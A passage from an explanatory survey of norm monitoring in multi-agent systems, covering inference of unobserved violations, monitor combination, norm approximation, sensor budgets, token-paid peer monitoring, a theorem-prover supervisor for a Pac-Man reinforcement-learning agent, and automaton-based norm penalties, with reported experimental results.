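2. In the second round a camera recorded r3 going from a to b. A robot can only leave an office it is in, so r3 was in a after the first round.
3. A robot cannot be in two offices at once, which rules out d and f. So r3 went from e to a.
4. The instance F move(R2, L1, a) applied in the first round, and r3 violated it.

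Criado and Such call this an identified violation, because the monitor can identify the action that broke the norm. It has less information about r2, which no camera recorded in either round. The corridors from d lead only to a and e, which both contained a robot at the start, so r2 violated the norm whichever way it went. This is a discovered violation, because the monitor can infer that r2 broke the norm but not which action broke it. That is enough to ban an agent or watch it more closely. If the penalty depends on which norm the agent broke, Criado and Such suggest a presumption of innocence, under which the monitor assumes the agent broke the least important one.

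The verdict on r2 holds only because moving is the only action in the model and every robot acts in every round. If r2 could have waited in d, the monitor could not tell whether it had done anything wrong. The verdict on r3 would still hold, because r3 demonstrably changed offices.

Incomplete observation affects obligations and prohibitions differently. One recorded action can prove that an agent has violated a prohibition or fulfilled an obligation. But proving that nobody violated the prohibition, or that the obligation went unfulfilled, requires knowing every action in the round.

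### Exact and approximate reconstruction

Full reconstruction, the exact method, lists every combination of actions that the unobserved agents could have performed together, and accepts only actions that appear in all of them. The first round has two combinations, one where r2 goes to a and one where r2 goes to e. Both include r3's move to a, so the monitor accepts that move. As long as the model of the building is correct and the cameras are accurate, this method never reports a violation by a robot that did not commit one.

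Its worst-case complexity is O(|Ag|^(|D| × I)), where |Ag| is the number of agents, |D| is the number of action types and I is the largest number of instances (ways to fill in the details) of any one type. With ten agents and one action type that has twenty instances, the bound is already 10²⁰.

Approximate reconstruction lists the possible actions of each unobserved agent separately. If only one action remains for an agent, the monitor accepts it as the agent's action. If several remain and all of them are forbidden, the monitor reports a discovered violation. This reduces the computation to O(|Ag|² × |D| × I), which is 2,000 for the same numbers.

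The approximate method loses information about how agents' actions depend on one another. Suppose that lifting a table takes two robots, and a camera shows one robot's only possible partner somewhere else. Full reconstruction rules out the lift. The approximate method keeps it on the list of actions the robot may have taken, and may then be unable to tell what the robot did. Its lists include every possible action and sometimes impossible ones too, so the method can miss violations but never reports false ones.

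### Detection rates

Criado and Such simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots, choosing the locations of corridors and cameras and the robots' moves at random. They repeated each 100-step simulation 100 times. The baseline was a traditional monitor that uses only recorded actions. Full reconstruction was too slow for most of these buildings, so they tested it in small ones with at most 10 offices and 5 robots. The table gives the percentage of violations detected, with discovered violations after the plus sign.

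| Corridors with cameras | Large: recordings only | Large: approximate | Small: recordings only | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 |

The approximate method identifies almost as many violations as the full one. Its total is often higher because it also reports discovered violations, which the full method does not. But this test is easy for the approximate method because there is only one norm and the moves do not depend on one another.

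The layout of the building made a large difference, because reconstruction works well when agents have few options but adds little when they can go anywhere. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, the approximate method identified 98% of violations, against 51% for the traditional monitor. When corridors joined every office to every other, the approximate method identified 49% (plus 7% discovered) and the traditional monitor 42%.

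A second set of experiments used randomly generated actions and norms, including actions that require other actions at the same time. In small scenarios where the monitor observed 40% of actions, full reconstruction found 56% of violations, the approximate method 45% and the traditional monitor 32%. In large scenarios, the approximate method identified 36% of violations even when the probability of observing an action was zero. The monitor still had some information in that case, because it could always tell which agents had done nothing, and agents did nothing only when no action was open to them.

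### Combining monitors or weakening the norm

When inference is not enough, a designer can add monitors. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) studies when a set of monitors is good enough for a norm. It defines a norm as a set of permitted runs, where a run is an infinite history of the system. A monitor maps each run to the set of runs that might have taken place, given what the monitor can observe. It detects a violation if every run in that set breaks the norm. The discovered violation by r2 fits this definition because r2 breaks the norm whether it goes to a or to e.

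A monitor is sound if it reports only real violations, complete if it reports all of them, and sufficient if it does both. Combining monitors means intersecting their sets of possible runs, so a run remains possible only if no monitor rules it out.

In one example, two cars approach a bottleneck from opposite directions. If both are waiting, the car from the right must go first, and the two must never be in the bottleneck together. One monitor detects the left car entering while the right car waits. Another detects the left car entering while the right car is already inside, and a third detects both cars entering at once. Each monitor misses some violations, but together they detect them all, because every violation starts in one of these three ways.

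Bulling and colleagues prove a general test for whether a set of monitors is sufficient, where each monitor checks whether a run satisfies one temporal-logic formula. A set of n monitors sorts the runs into at most 2ⁿ classes, and it is sufficient exactly when no class contains both compliant and violating runs. Checking this is PSPACE-complete, as hard as checking an ordinary temporal-logic property of the system. Deciding whether some selection from a given set of monitors would be sufficient is no harder. Bulling and colleagues leave the cost of the monitors to future work.

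In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) keep the monitor as it is and change the norm. In their example, a road has a limit of 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera can check a ban on exceeding 70, so that ban replaces the original limit. Drivers going 70 now escape, but any driver caught at 80 has also broken the original limit.

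The general method replaces each part of a norm with the closest expression that the monitor can evaluate and that makes violations rarer. Prohibitions and obligations both get a narrower condition. A prohibition also gets a narrower ban and a deadline no later than the original, while an obligation gets a broader description of what counts as fulfilment and a deadline no earlier than the original.

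Alechina and colleagues prove that the replacement norm is optimal. Every run that violates it also violates the old norm, and any other replacement with this property misses at least as many violations. They also prove that finding the replacement is at least as hard as the interpolation problem in propositional logic, whose solutions can be exponentially long under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their method takes exponential time, and a much faster one for the general case is therefore unlikely.

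The new norm may also be a poor substitute for the old one. Another of their examples is a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback on time. A program cannot easily judge the feedback, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer who knows this can comply by sending a grade and some padding. Criado and Such add that some norms cannot be changed. An online market such as eBay, for example, cannot rewrite trading law to make compliance easier to monitor.

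### Choosing sensors on a budget

Most owners cannot afford to observe everything. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, gives the monitor a budget and has it choose which sensors to install. Her example is a smart home with three norms, which forbid raising the thermostat, lowering it, and opening a window while the air conditioning is on. A sensor on the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5, a window sensor costs 1, and the budget is 5.

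Suppose the owner buys the cheap window sensor. Someone then switches on the air conditioning, raises the thermostat and opens the window. The monitor observes the window opening but has no information that the air conditioning is on, so it detects neither violation. With the other sensor, it detects the thermostat change but not the window opening.

To choose between sensors, Criado scores each norm by the share of its parts (the regulated action and the literals in its activation and expiration conditions) that the sensors reveal. The scores add up to 8/3 for the air-conditioning sensor and 1/3 for the window sensor, so the monitor picks the air-conditioning sensor. However, the window norm contributes 2/3 to the total of 8/3, even though this sensor can never detect violations of that norm because it does not register the window opening. The score is therefore only a rough guide to how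 many violations the sensors will catch.

Finding the best set of sensors is NP-hard. Criado proves that the score has diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. A fast greedy algorithm can therefore guarantee at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible score. It builds one set by repeatedly adding the sensor with the highest value and another by repeatedly adding the one with the best value for money, then keeps whichever set scores higher. Criado also proves that the monitor reports a violation only when one has occurred.

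In random simulations, the algorithm did much better than this guarantee. In scenarios small enough to try every set of sensors, it detected 89% of the violations and fulfilments that the best set detected. It detected 7–16% more than a monitor that bought the cheapest sensors until the budget ran out. A monitor that predicted the agents' next actions and chose new sensors at every step detected slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Criado's monitor needed 71–94% less time.

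Criado's monitor beat the predictive one by 17–114% on four standard sets of planning problems, to which she had added random norms. In three of the four sets, the agents' next moves were hard to predict. Changing sensors also has a drawback, because a monitor that stops observing an action can no longer rule out that someone performed it.

### Paying agents in tokens to monitor each other

In Criado's design, the system's owner pays for monitoring. Fines could cover the expense, but in an open system an agent can leave without paying and return under another name. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the agents monitor each other and be paid in scrip, tokens that are good only for using the system.

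In one model, agents submit posts to a website that bans, for example, copyrighted images. Submitting a post costs one token, and publishing it is worth 1 to the agent. A volunteer checks each post before it appears, which takes effort valued at between 0 and 1. The volunteer earns tokens only for finding a violation, in which case the website discards the post.

In the inadvertent setting, agents break the norm by accident with probability b. Finding a bad post earns 1/b tokens, so a check earns one token on average. For example, if one post in five is bad, finding one earns five tokens.

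The total number of tokens has to stay constant, because nobody needs to volunteer if there are too many, and many agents cannot post if there are too few. The agents keep the total constant by acting as the bank themselves. A randomly chosen agent who holds fewer than a set maximum receives the token for a post, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward.

Each agent volunteers whenever it has fewer than k tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, if there are enough agents and they value future gains almost as highly as present ones, there is a threshold k that makes this an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy. In this equilibrium, a volunteer checks every post and no bad post appears.

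The result assumes that a check always finds a violation, that others can verify the evidence at negligible cost, and that all agents have the same costs and benefits. The average number of tokens per agent must also stay below the threshold, so that someone is always willing to volunteer. In another equilibrium nobody volunteers, so the designer has to announce the better equilibrium and ask agents to follow it.

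In the strategic setting, agents choose whether to break the norm, and a bad post is worth κ, which is greater than 1. Perfect enforcement is then impossible in equilibrium:

1. If volunteers caught every bad post, agents would submit only good ones.
2. Volunteers would then have nothing to find, so they would skip the check and report that the post was fine.
3. Without real checks, agents would do better by submitting bad posts.

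The solution is to check each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, and to decide whether to check it after the agent has submitted it. A bad post then gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth κ if it does, so on average it is worth 1, the same as a good post. The designer picks a tolerable rate of bad submissions, β*, and sets the reward at 1/β* tokens. Checks become more frequent when bad submissions exceed that rate and rarer when they fall below it. With κ = 2 and β* = 1%, volunteers check half of all posts and earn 100 tokens for each bad one they find, and about one submission in 200 is a bad post that appears on the site. The designer cannot aim for zero bad submissions, because volunteers need some violations to find.

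The theorems require a "sufficiently large" number of agents, and simulations suggest that 1,000 is enough. Alechina and colleagues gave the agents two tokens each on average, with a threshold of 5 and b = 0.2. Over a million rounds, the token distribution stayed very close to the predicted one. When they started with the most unequal distribution possible, the distribution approached the predicted one within about five rounds per agent. The simulated agents were programmed to follow the threshold strategy, so these runs test whether the token economy is stable, not whether agents would choose to volunteer.

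New agents start without tokens, which removes the incentive to leave and rejoin under another name. Groups cannot gain by colluding, because the agents who check a post and pay the reward are chosen at random. However, a single malicious agent can halt the system by lying about balances, since all agents track everyone's balance and the system stops if they disagree. The designer can prevent this by adding a protocol for reaching agreement despite liars. The method covers only norms that forbid a single action or state. It could enforce Heathhedge's ban on ordering parts from Cmans, but not its duty to repair an engine within seven days.

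## Checking each move of a Pac-Man player with a theorem prover

The monitors for robots had to infer from outside what an agent had already done. A designer who can modify the agent can instead attach a normative supervisor, which has access to the agent's information about the current state and can intervene before the agent acts. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes such a supervisor for a program that plays the arcade game Pac-Man.

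Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells that holds 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. The player earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point at each time step. If Pac-Man runs into a ghost, the game ends and the player loses 500 points. Two power pellets make the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts, so a norm against eating ghosts can lower the player's score by up to 800 points.

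Noothigattu and colleagues had already trained a "vegan" Pac-Man to respect this norm in 2019. Neufeld and colleagues object that a player trained this way cannot explain its moves, and that a designer who changes the norm has to retrain it. Their supervisor leaves the trained player unchanged and only limits the moves it can choose from. Neufeld later named this technique online compliance checking.

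### Defeasible deontic logic

The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic, in which a theory consists of facts, rules and a ranking that settles which of two conflicting rules is stronger. The rules come in three kinds, which textbooks usually illustrate with birds:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. Sparrows are birds.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something speaks against it. Birds fly.
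- A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion. Learning that a bird is a penguin blocks the conclusion that it flies, without proving that it doesn't.

A C after the arrow marks a constitutive rule, whose conclusion is a fact, and an O marks a regulative rule, whose conclusion is an obligation. The ban on eating with one's fingers is written meal ⇒O ¬fingers. The exception for asparagus is written as the defeater asparagus ⇝O fingers, which gives the diner a strong permission. A host who requires guests to eat asparagus with their fingers needs the defeasible rule asparagus ⇒O fingers instead, ranked above the ban.

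The logic proves that p is obligatory if two conditions hold:

1. At least one strict or defeasible regulative rule for p applies, meaning that the theory proves everything the rule requires.
2. Every regulative rule for ¬p either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule for p that does. Only a strict or defeasible rule can beat a defeater, because a defeater expresses a permission and two opposite permissions do not conflict.

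A proof therefore consists of an argument, followed by the counterarguments and the replies to them. At an ordinary meal the asparagus rule does not apply, so the ban is provable. When there is asparagus, the defeater applies and no stronger rule overrides it, so the ban is not provable. If two defeasible norms of equal rank conflict, the logic proves neither. It is as cautious here as the grounded extension, but it makes a supervisor permissive, because an action that is not provably forbidden stays on the list.

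Computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the theory. Neufeld and colleagues use an existing theorem prover for this logic, SPINdle.

### One move through the loop

Suppose Pac-Man is in cell (2,3), a scared ghost is in the next cell to the north, (2,4), and there are no walls nearby.

1. The agent sends the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves: North, South, East, West and Stop.
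2. The supervisor turns this information into facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) and scared.
3. It adds the norm, ⇒O ¬eat. The rule has no condition, and it is defeasible so that a designer can add exceptions later.
4. It adds constitutive rules for the current positions, such as pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) →C inNorthRange. A ghost is in north range if it is in the cell to the north or one step from that cell, since it could move there at the same moment as Pac-Man.
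5. It adds rules that connect eating with moving, such as scared, inNorthRange, O ¬eat ⇒O ¬North.
6. SPINdle derives inNorthRange, then O ¬eat, then O ¬North. It also derives O ¬Stop, because the ghost could step onto Pac-Man.
7. The supervisor deletes North and Stop. The player picks whichever of South, East and West has the highest Q-value.

The norm base also includes a constraint that Pac-Man can perform only one action at a time, so performing one action counts as not performing the others. An obligation to go north would then forbid the other four moves. The constraint has no effect in the vegan norm base because it contains only a prohibition.

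The underlying constitutive norm is that moving north counts as eating the ghost. The rule in step 5 looks reversed because it derives a ban on moving north from the ban on eating the ghost. Neufeld and colleagues wrote it this way because their supervisor removes a move only if SPINdle proves that the move itself is forbidden. As a precaution, the rule forbids even moves that only might lead to eating a ghost.

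The supervisor regenerates the positional rules for every state, which keeps the theory small. The theory rarely contained more than 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to compute the conclusions.

### When every move breaks the norm

Sometimes no move complies. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, prove that this happens to a vegan Pac-Man in only two situations. Either it is in a corridor or a bend with a scared ghost on each side, or it is in a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. With three or more exits, they argue, two ghosts cannot block every way out. (This assumes that no ghost can stand diagonally between two exits, where it would block both.)

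In such a state the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each possible move, it adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, runs SPINdle again and reads from the log which rules applied and which were defeated. The move's score is the number of applied rules minus the number defeated. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring move to the player, and if several moves tie, the player chooses among them by Q-value. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, who held that when commands in the Vedas conflict, one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

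The supervisor also saves a report with the state of the game and the available moves. In one reported state, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was around the corner to the northwest, so East, West and Stop were all forbidden. Neufeld and colleagues used this state to test the contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so standing still. With this rule in the norm base, East and West each broke two norms and Stop broke only one, so the supervisor recommended Stop. This shows the method can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation, although they tested it in only one state.

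Because the score counts rules, a designer can give a norm more weight by stating it twice. Neufeld's doctoral dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), does this in an "unfair vegan" game, where a second rule against eating the blue ghost makes eating the orange one the lesser violation. Duplicating a norm by accident therefore also changes the supervisor's recommendations. Neufeld could not prove in general that the highest-scoring move causes the fewest violations, because the count depends on how the designer has written the constitutive norms.

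### Scores and ghosts eaten

Neufeld and colleagues used two trained players. The "safe" player learned to avoid all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. The "hungry" player learned to hunt scared ghosts. In 2021 they ran 100 games in each condition.

| Norm base | Player | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
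| No supervisor | Safe | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| No supervisor | Hungry | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Vegan | Safe | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegetarian (only blue ghosts forbidden) | Hungry | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian with danger zones | Hungry | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

In 2022 the players received more training and played 1,000 games in each condition. The table includes the unfair vegan game from the dissertation.

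| Norm base | Player | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| No supervisor | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Unfair vegan | Hungry | 90.6% | 1,208 | 0.002 / 0.034 |
| Vegetarian | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
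| Vegetarian with danger zones | Hungry | 90.1% | 1,361 | 0.00 / 0.81 |
| Vegan, all-or-nothing | Hungry | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Vegan, switching to vegetarian | Hungry | 90.6% | 1,216 | 0.025 / 0.043 |
| Vegan, cautious | Hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | Hungry | 0% | −175 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The main result is that the vegan norm cut the hungry player's average from 1.74 ghosts eaten per game to 0.043, while the player won as often as before. Its average score fell by about 400 points, most of which it had earned by eating ghosts. Noothigattu's trained player did about as well, with 0.03 ghosts per game and an average score of 1,268.5. The supervisor's advantage is therefore that designers can change the norms and inspect the reasons, not that the player behaves better.

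The hungry vegan ate no ghosts in the shorter 2021 test, but it ate 43 in the longer test of 1,000 games. According to the violation reports, it ate all of them in states where no move complied. In the unfair vegan game, the player ate only two blue ghosts, both in dead ends where it had no orange ghost to eat instead.

The vegetarian player of 2021 ate one blue ghost. The logs showed that if Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared before deciding who eats whom. Pac-Man then eats a ghost that was not scared when the supervisor approved the move. Neufeld and colleagues then forbade Pac-Man to enter certain danger zones when a ghost is near. With this rule the player ate no blue ghosts, but a drop from one to none in 100 games is weak evidence that the rule helped. The better-trained players of 2022 ate no blue ghosts with or without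 it.

Two of the norm bases contain permissions that depend on an earlier violation. In the all-or-nothing game, a defeater lifts the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game once Pac-Man has eaten one. In the switching game, it lifts the ban only for ghosts of the colour already eaten. The player committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts in the all-or-nothing game, and committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts in the switching game. Neufeld and colleagues think that the extra points taught the player to get into situations where it had to eat a ghost. If so, the permission encouraged violations. The plain vegan game had fewer violations, at most 43, but chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

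In the cautious game, Pac-Man was forbidden to enter the cells with power pellets, so the ghosts never became scared. It could still win without those pellets, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The ban created four new dead ends where ghosts could trap it. The player's Q-values also did not reflect the ban. When the supervisor removed the best move, the second-best was sometimes Stop, and Pac-Man stood still until a ghost arrived. The over-cautious version closed off whole regions around the power pellets, including food that Pac-Man needed, so it could not win.

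### The cost of looking one step ahead

The cautious games show the main weakness of online compliance checking. The supervisor checks only the next move, and the player chose its strategy without knowing the norms. A legal move can therefore lead into a state where every further move is a violation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and it has to turn back, although it could have taken a legal route from the start. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) adds that if the street leading to the entrance is one-way, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally.

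In a small maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, the supervisor made the player much worse at the game. The player's win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 442 points to 25, though the average number of ghosts it ate per game also fell, from 0.851 to zero. In the dissertation, Neufeld suggests that the small maze has few safe places, so a player that can't make its preferred move is more likely to die.

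A designer could avoid this with shielding, a technique that computes in advance which actions might lead to an unsafe state. But shielding requires a model of how the environment behaves, whereas the supervisor needs only the agent's current observations and some basic rules of the game.

### Training on the supervisor's verdicts

Neufeld addresses the problem with norm-guided reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from the supervisor's verdicts during training. The agent keeps its ordinary reward and receives a second one, which is −1 if SPINdle proves the chosen action forbidden in the current state and 0 otherwise. It learns a separate set of Q-values from each reward. The ordinary Q-values, Qₓ, estimate future points, while the normative ones, Q_N, estimate future violations as a negative number, with later violations discounted. An action that is legal now but leads into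 a trap therefore gets a low Q_N.

The agent then chooses lexicographically, in the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N, which are those with the fewest expected violations.
2. Among these, take the one with the highest Qₓ.

A variant uses a threshold C and replaces Q_N by the smaller of Q_N and C, so all actions with a Q_N above C count as equally good on the first criterion. Suppose North has a Q_N of −0.4 and a Qₓ of 300, East has −0.05 and 250, and South has 0 and 100. The strict rule picks South. With C at −0.1, East and South tie on the first criterion, and the variant picks East for its higher Qₓ. Neufeld sets C to 0, which gives the strict rule, since Q_N is never positive.

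The size of the penalty does not matter under the strict rule. Doubling it doubles every Q_N and leaves their order unchanged, so the designer need not decide how many points a violation is worth. Neufeld also tested a weighted sum, Qₓ + w·Q_N, which leads to the same behaviour if the designer finds a large enough weight w.

For the experiments, Neufeld stated the vegan norm more abstractly, saying that Pac-Man ought to be benevolent, that eating a person is not benevolent, and that eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The agents played 1,000 games in each condition. The lexicographic rule and the weighted sum gave identical results in the small maze. The full-maze figures for norm-guided training are from the weighted sum.

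| Maze | Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Small | Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Small | Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0.000 |
| Small | Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| Full | Ordinary | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Full | Norm-guided | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
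| Full | Ordinary | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Full | Norm-guided | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

In the small maze, training alone removed five-sixths of the violations, and adding the supervisor during play removed all the rest except the accident with the power pellet. Apparently, the trained agent could have avoided most of its violations by choosing a different move at the time. Training and supervision together also won more games than any other condition, because the agent had learned a strategy that fits the norm. In the full maze, the combination again ate the fewest ghosts, but the difference between training alone (34 ghosts) and the supervisor alone (43) is too small to rank them.

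The full maze has too many states to list, so the agent estimates its Q-values from a few features, such as how many ghosts are within one step. This caused two problems. Under the strict lexicographic rule, Pac-Man never left its starting cell, where it could not violate any norm, and Neufeld left that agent out of the results. When a new norm permitted eating the blue ghost, the agent still avoided both ghosts because its features did not distinguish their colours. After Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts per game, but it also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

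### Counting violations

Unlike the original supervisor, norm-guided training gives the agent no reason to prefer the lesser evil, because it penalizes every forbidden action equally. In the 2024 paper, Neufeld demonstrates this with a different game, in which a merchant crosses a map, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, try to escape or negotiate by unloading its goods. A "pacifist" norm base forbids entering dangerous areas and obliges a merchant who is attacked in one to negotiate. The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area. After norm-guided training it fought there, because fighting and unloading carried the same penalty and fighting let it keep its goods.

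The repair starts by redefining a violation as anything that SPINdle can prove obligatory but cannot prove to be the case, once the supervisor has added the chosen action to the facts. Constitutive norms can then derive negotiating from unloading. The old rules worked in reverse and failed when an agent had two ways of fulfilling an obligation. If singing also counted as negotiating, those rules would make both singing and unloading obligatory, and the constraint of one action at a time would then forbid both. Under the new definition, either action fulfils the obligation.

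The definition treats whatever SPINdle cannot prove as not having happened, much as the contract monitor treats unreported events. Some norms therefore need a default. For example, a merchant who must be environmentally friendly would violate the norm by doing nothing, so Neufeld adds a rule that the merchant is environmentally friendly unless something shows otherwise.

With this definition the supervisor can count how many norms an action breaks, and the count becomes a new second step in the selection rule:

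1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Among these, keep the ones that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, take the one with the highest Qₓ.

Fighting breaks two of the pacifist's norms and unloading breaks one, so the merchant now unloads. In a map with four dangerous areas, it entered the second because the detour led through two more. An agent that gave priority to minimizing current violations would have taken the detour and committed more violations overall.

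The first step still counts the moves that break norms, not the norms broken, because the penalty is −1 whether a move breaks one norm or five. A plan with one move that breaks five norms therefore ranks above a plan with two moves that break one each. The second step matters only when actions tie exactly on Q_N. Such ties are easy to find on a small, predictable map but would be rare where the agent has to estimate Q_N.

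Neufeld also found a way to avoid running the theorem prover at every step. Before training, a program counts the violations for each action under every combination of the labels that the norms mention, and stores the counts in a table called the normative filter. Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds, and using it cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4,542 milliseconds to 21. But the table doubles in size with each additional label, so 20 labels give more than a million combinations.

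Neither the supervisor nor the filter can handle obligations with deadlines, because the theory describes only the current state. In the all-or-nothing game, Neufeld and colleagues had to program the supervisor to carry a record of any earlier violation from one state to the next. Heathhedge's seven-day deadline for repairing an engine would require a similar record of when the order arrived.

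## Detecting violations over time with automata

To tell whether an agent has missed a deadline, a system needs a record of when the duty began. The theorem-proving supervisor for Pac-Man checked each game state by itself, so it had no such record. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses automata to keep one. An automaton is a machine with a few states that changes state according to what is true at each step. When an automaton detects a violation, the agent loses points, and in training it learns to avoid the loss.

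Neufeld and colleagues call this combination of automata and penalties a normative restraining bolt. It adapts the restraining bolt, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues devised in 2019 for safety requirements and named after a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient.

### Formulas for violations

The automata are built from formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a logic for finite sequences of states. Besides ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if–then), LTLf has operators for time. ♢p means p holds now or at some later step, and □p means p holds now and at every later step. p U q, read "p until q", means q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before then. A standard procedure turns any LTLf formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that make the formula true.

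Formulas of this logic cannot faithfully state obligations, because they describe what happens rather than what ought to happen. For example, □¬fence is true if no fence ever stands. If the owner builds one, the formula is false, but the ban still applies. Contrary-to-duty obligations cause the same problem as in standard deontic logic, since □¬fence entails □(fence → white). Combining two conflicting norms would produce a formula that no trace can satisfy.

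Neufeld and colleagues therefore write down the conditions under which an agent breaks a norm. They follow the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations as rules whose violation necessarily brings a sanction. Each norm has its own formula and its own sanction, a number of points, so an agent that has broken the main norm still has a reason to obey the contrary-to-duty obligation.

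In the formulas below, the norm requires p, q is the condition that activates it, and d is the deadline. The last row covers a permission to omit p when a further circumstance e holds.

| Norm | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | ♢(q ∧ ¬p) | At some step q holds and p does not |
| Maintenance obligation | ♢(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) | At some step q holds, and then or later p fails, with no deadline before the failure |
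| Achievement obligation | ♢(q ∧ (¬p U d)) | At some step q holds, and then or later the deadline arrives, with p false at every step before it |
| Exception | ♢(q ∧ e ∧ ¬p) | At some step q and e hold and p does not |

Under the third formula, an agent that achieves p at the same step as the deadline is too late, but under the definition of Dell'Anna and colleagues it would comply.

When the agent satisfies the exception formula, it earns a reward equal to the penalty being cancelled. For example, one norm forbids the merchant from Neufeld's earlier game from taking wood from trees, but a permission lets it do so when it carries no wood. The merchant loses 100 points each time it takes wood and gets them back if it was carrying none. The penalty marks non-compliance, and the returned points show that the permission defeated the norm.

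### Two missed deadlines

Once the merchant is at home, another norm requires it to reach the market before sundown. The automaton for this norm has three states. It is idle until the merchant is at home, and then pending. If the merchant reaches the market, the automaton goes back to idle. If the sun goes down first, it moves to "violated" and the merchant pays the penalty r.

Suppose the merchant makes the trip on three days:

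| Step | True at this step | Automaton | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At home | Pending | |
| 2 | On the road | Pending | |
| 3 | Sundown | Violated, then reset to idle | r |
| 4 | At home | Pending | |
| 5 | At the market | Idle | |
| 6 | Sundown | Idle | |
| 7 | At home | Pending | |
| 8 | Sundown | Violated, then reset to idle | r |

The reset is an addition to the logic. Once a trace contains a missed deadline, "at some step the merchant missed a deadline" stays true from then on, so an ordinary automaton never leaves the "violated" state. The merchant would then pay at every step from step 3 onwards, whatever it did, and would have no reason to meet later deadlines. With the reset, the merchant pays twice, once for each missed deadline.

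After a violation of a maintenance obligation, the automaton returns to its previous state, because the obligation is still in force and the agent can violate it again at the next step. Read literally, this rule has two gaps. If the agent violates the obligation at the same step that activates it, the previous state is "idle", and the automaton can miss later violations. If the agent is violating the obligation when the deadline arrives, the automaton returns to "in force" and may penalise the agent after the obligation has ended.

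Q-learning requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, but the penalty at step 3 depends on where the merchant was at step 1. Neufeld and colleagues solve this by adding the state of every automaton to the agent's own state. The merchant can then learn that being on the road with a duty pending differs from being there without one. No theorem prover has to run during training, since a table stores every automaton's transitions. However, adding the automaton states enlarges the state space. Three norms, each with a three-state automaton, can multiply the number of states by 27.

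### Why rewarding compliance fails

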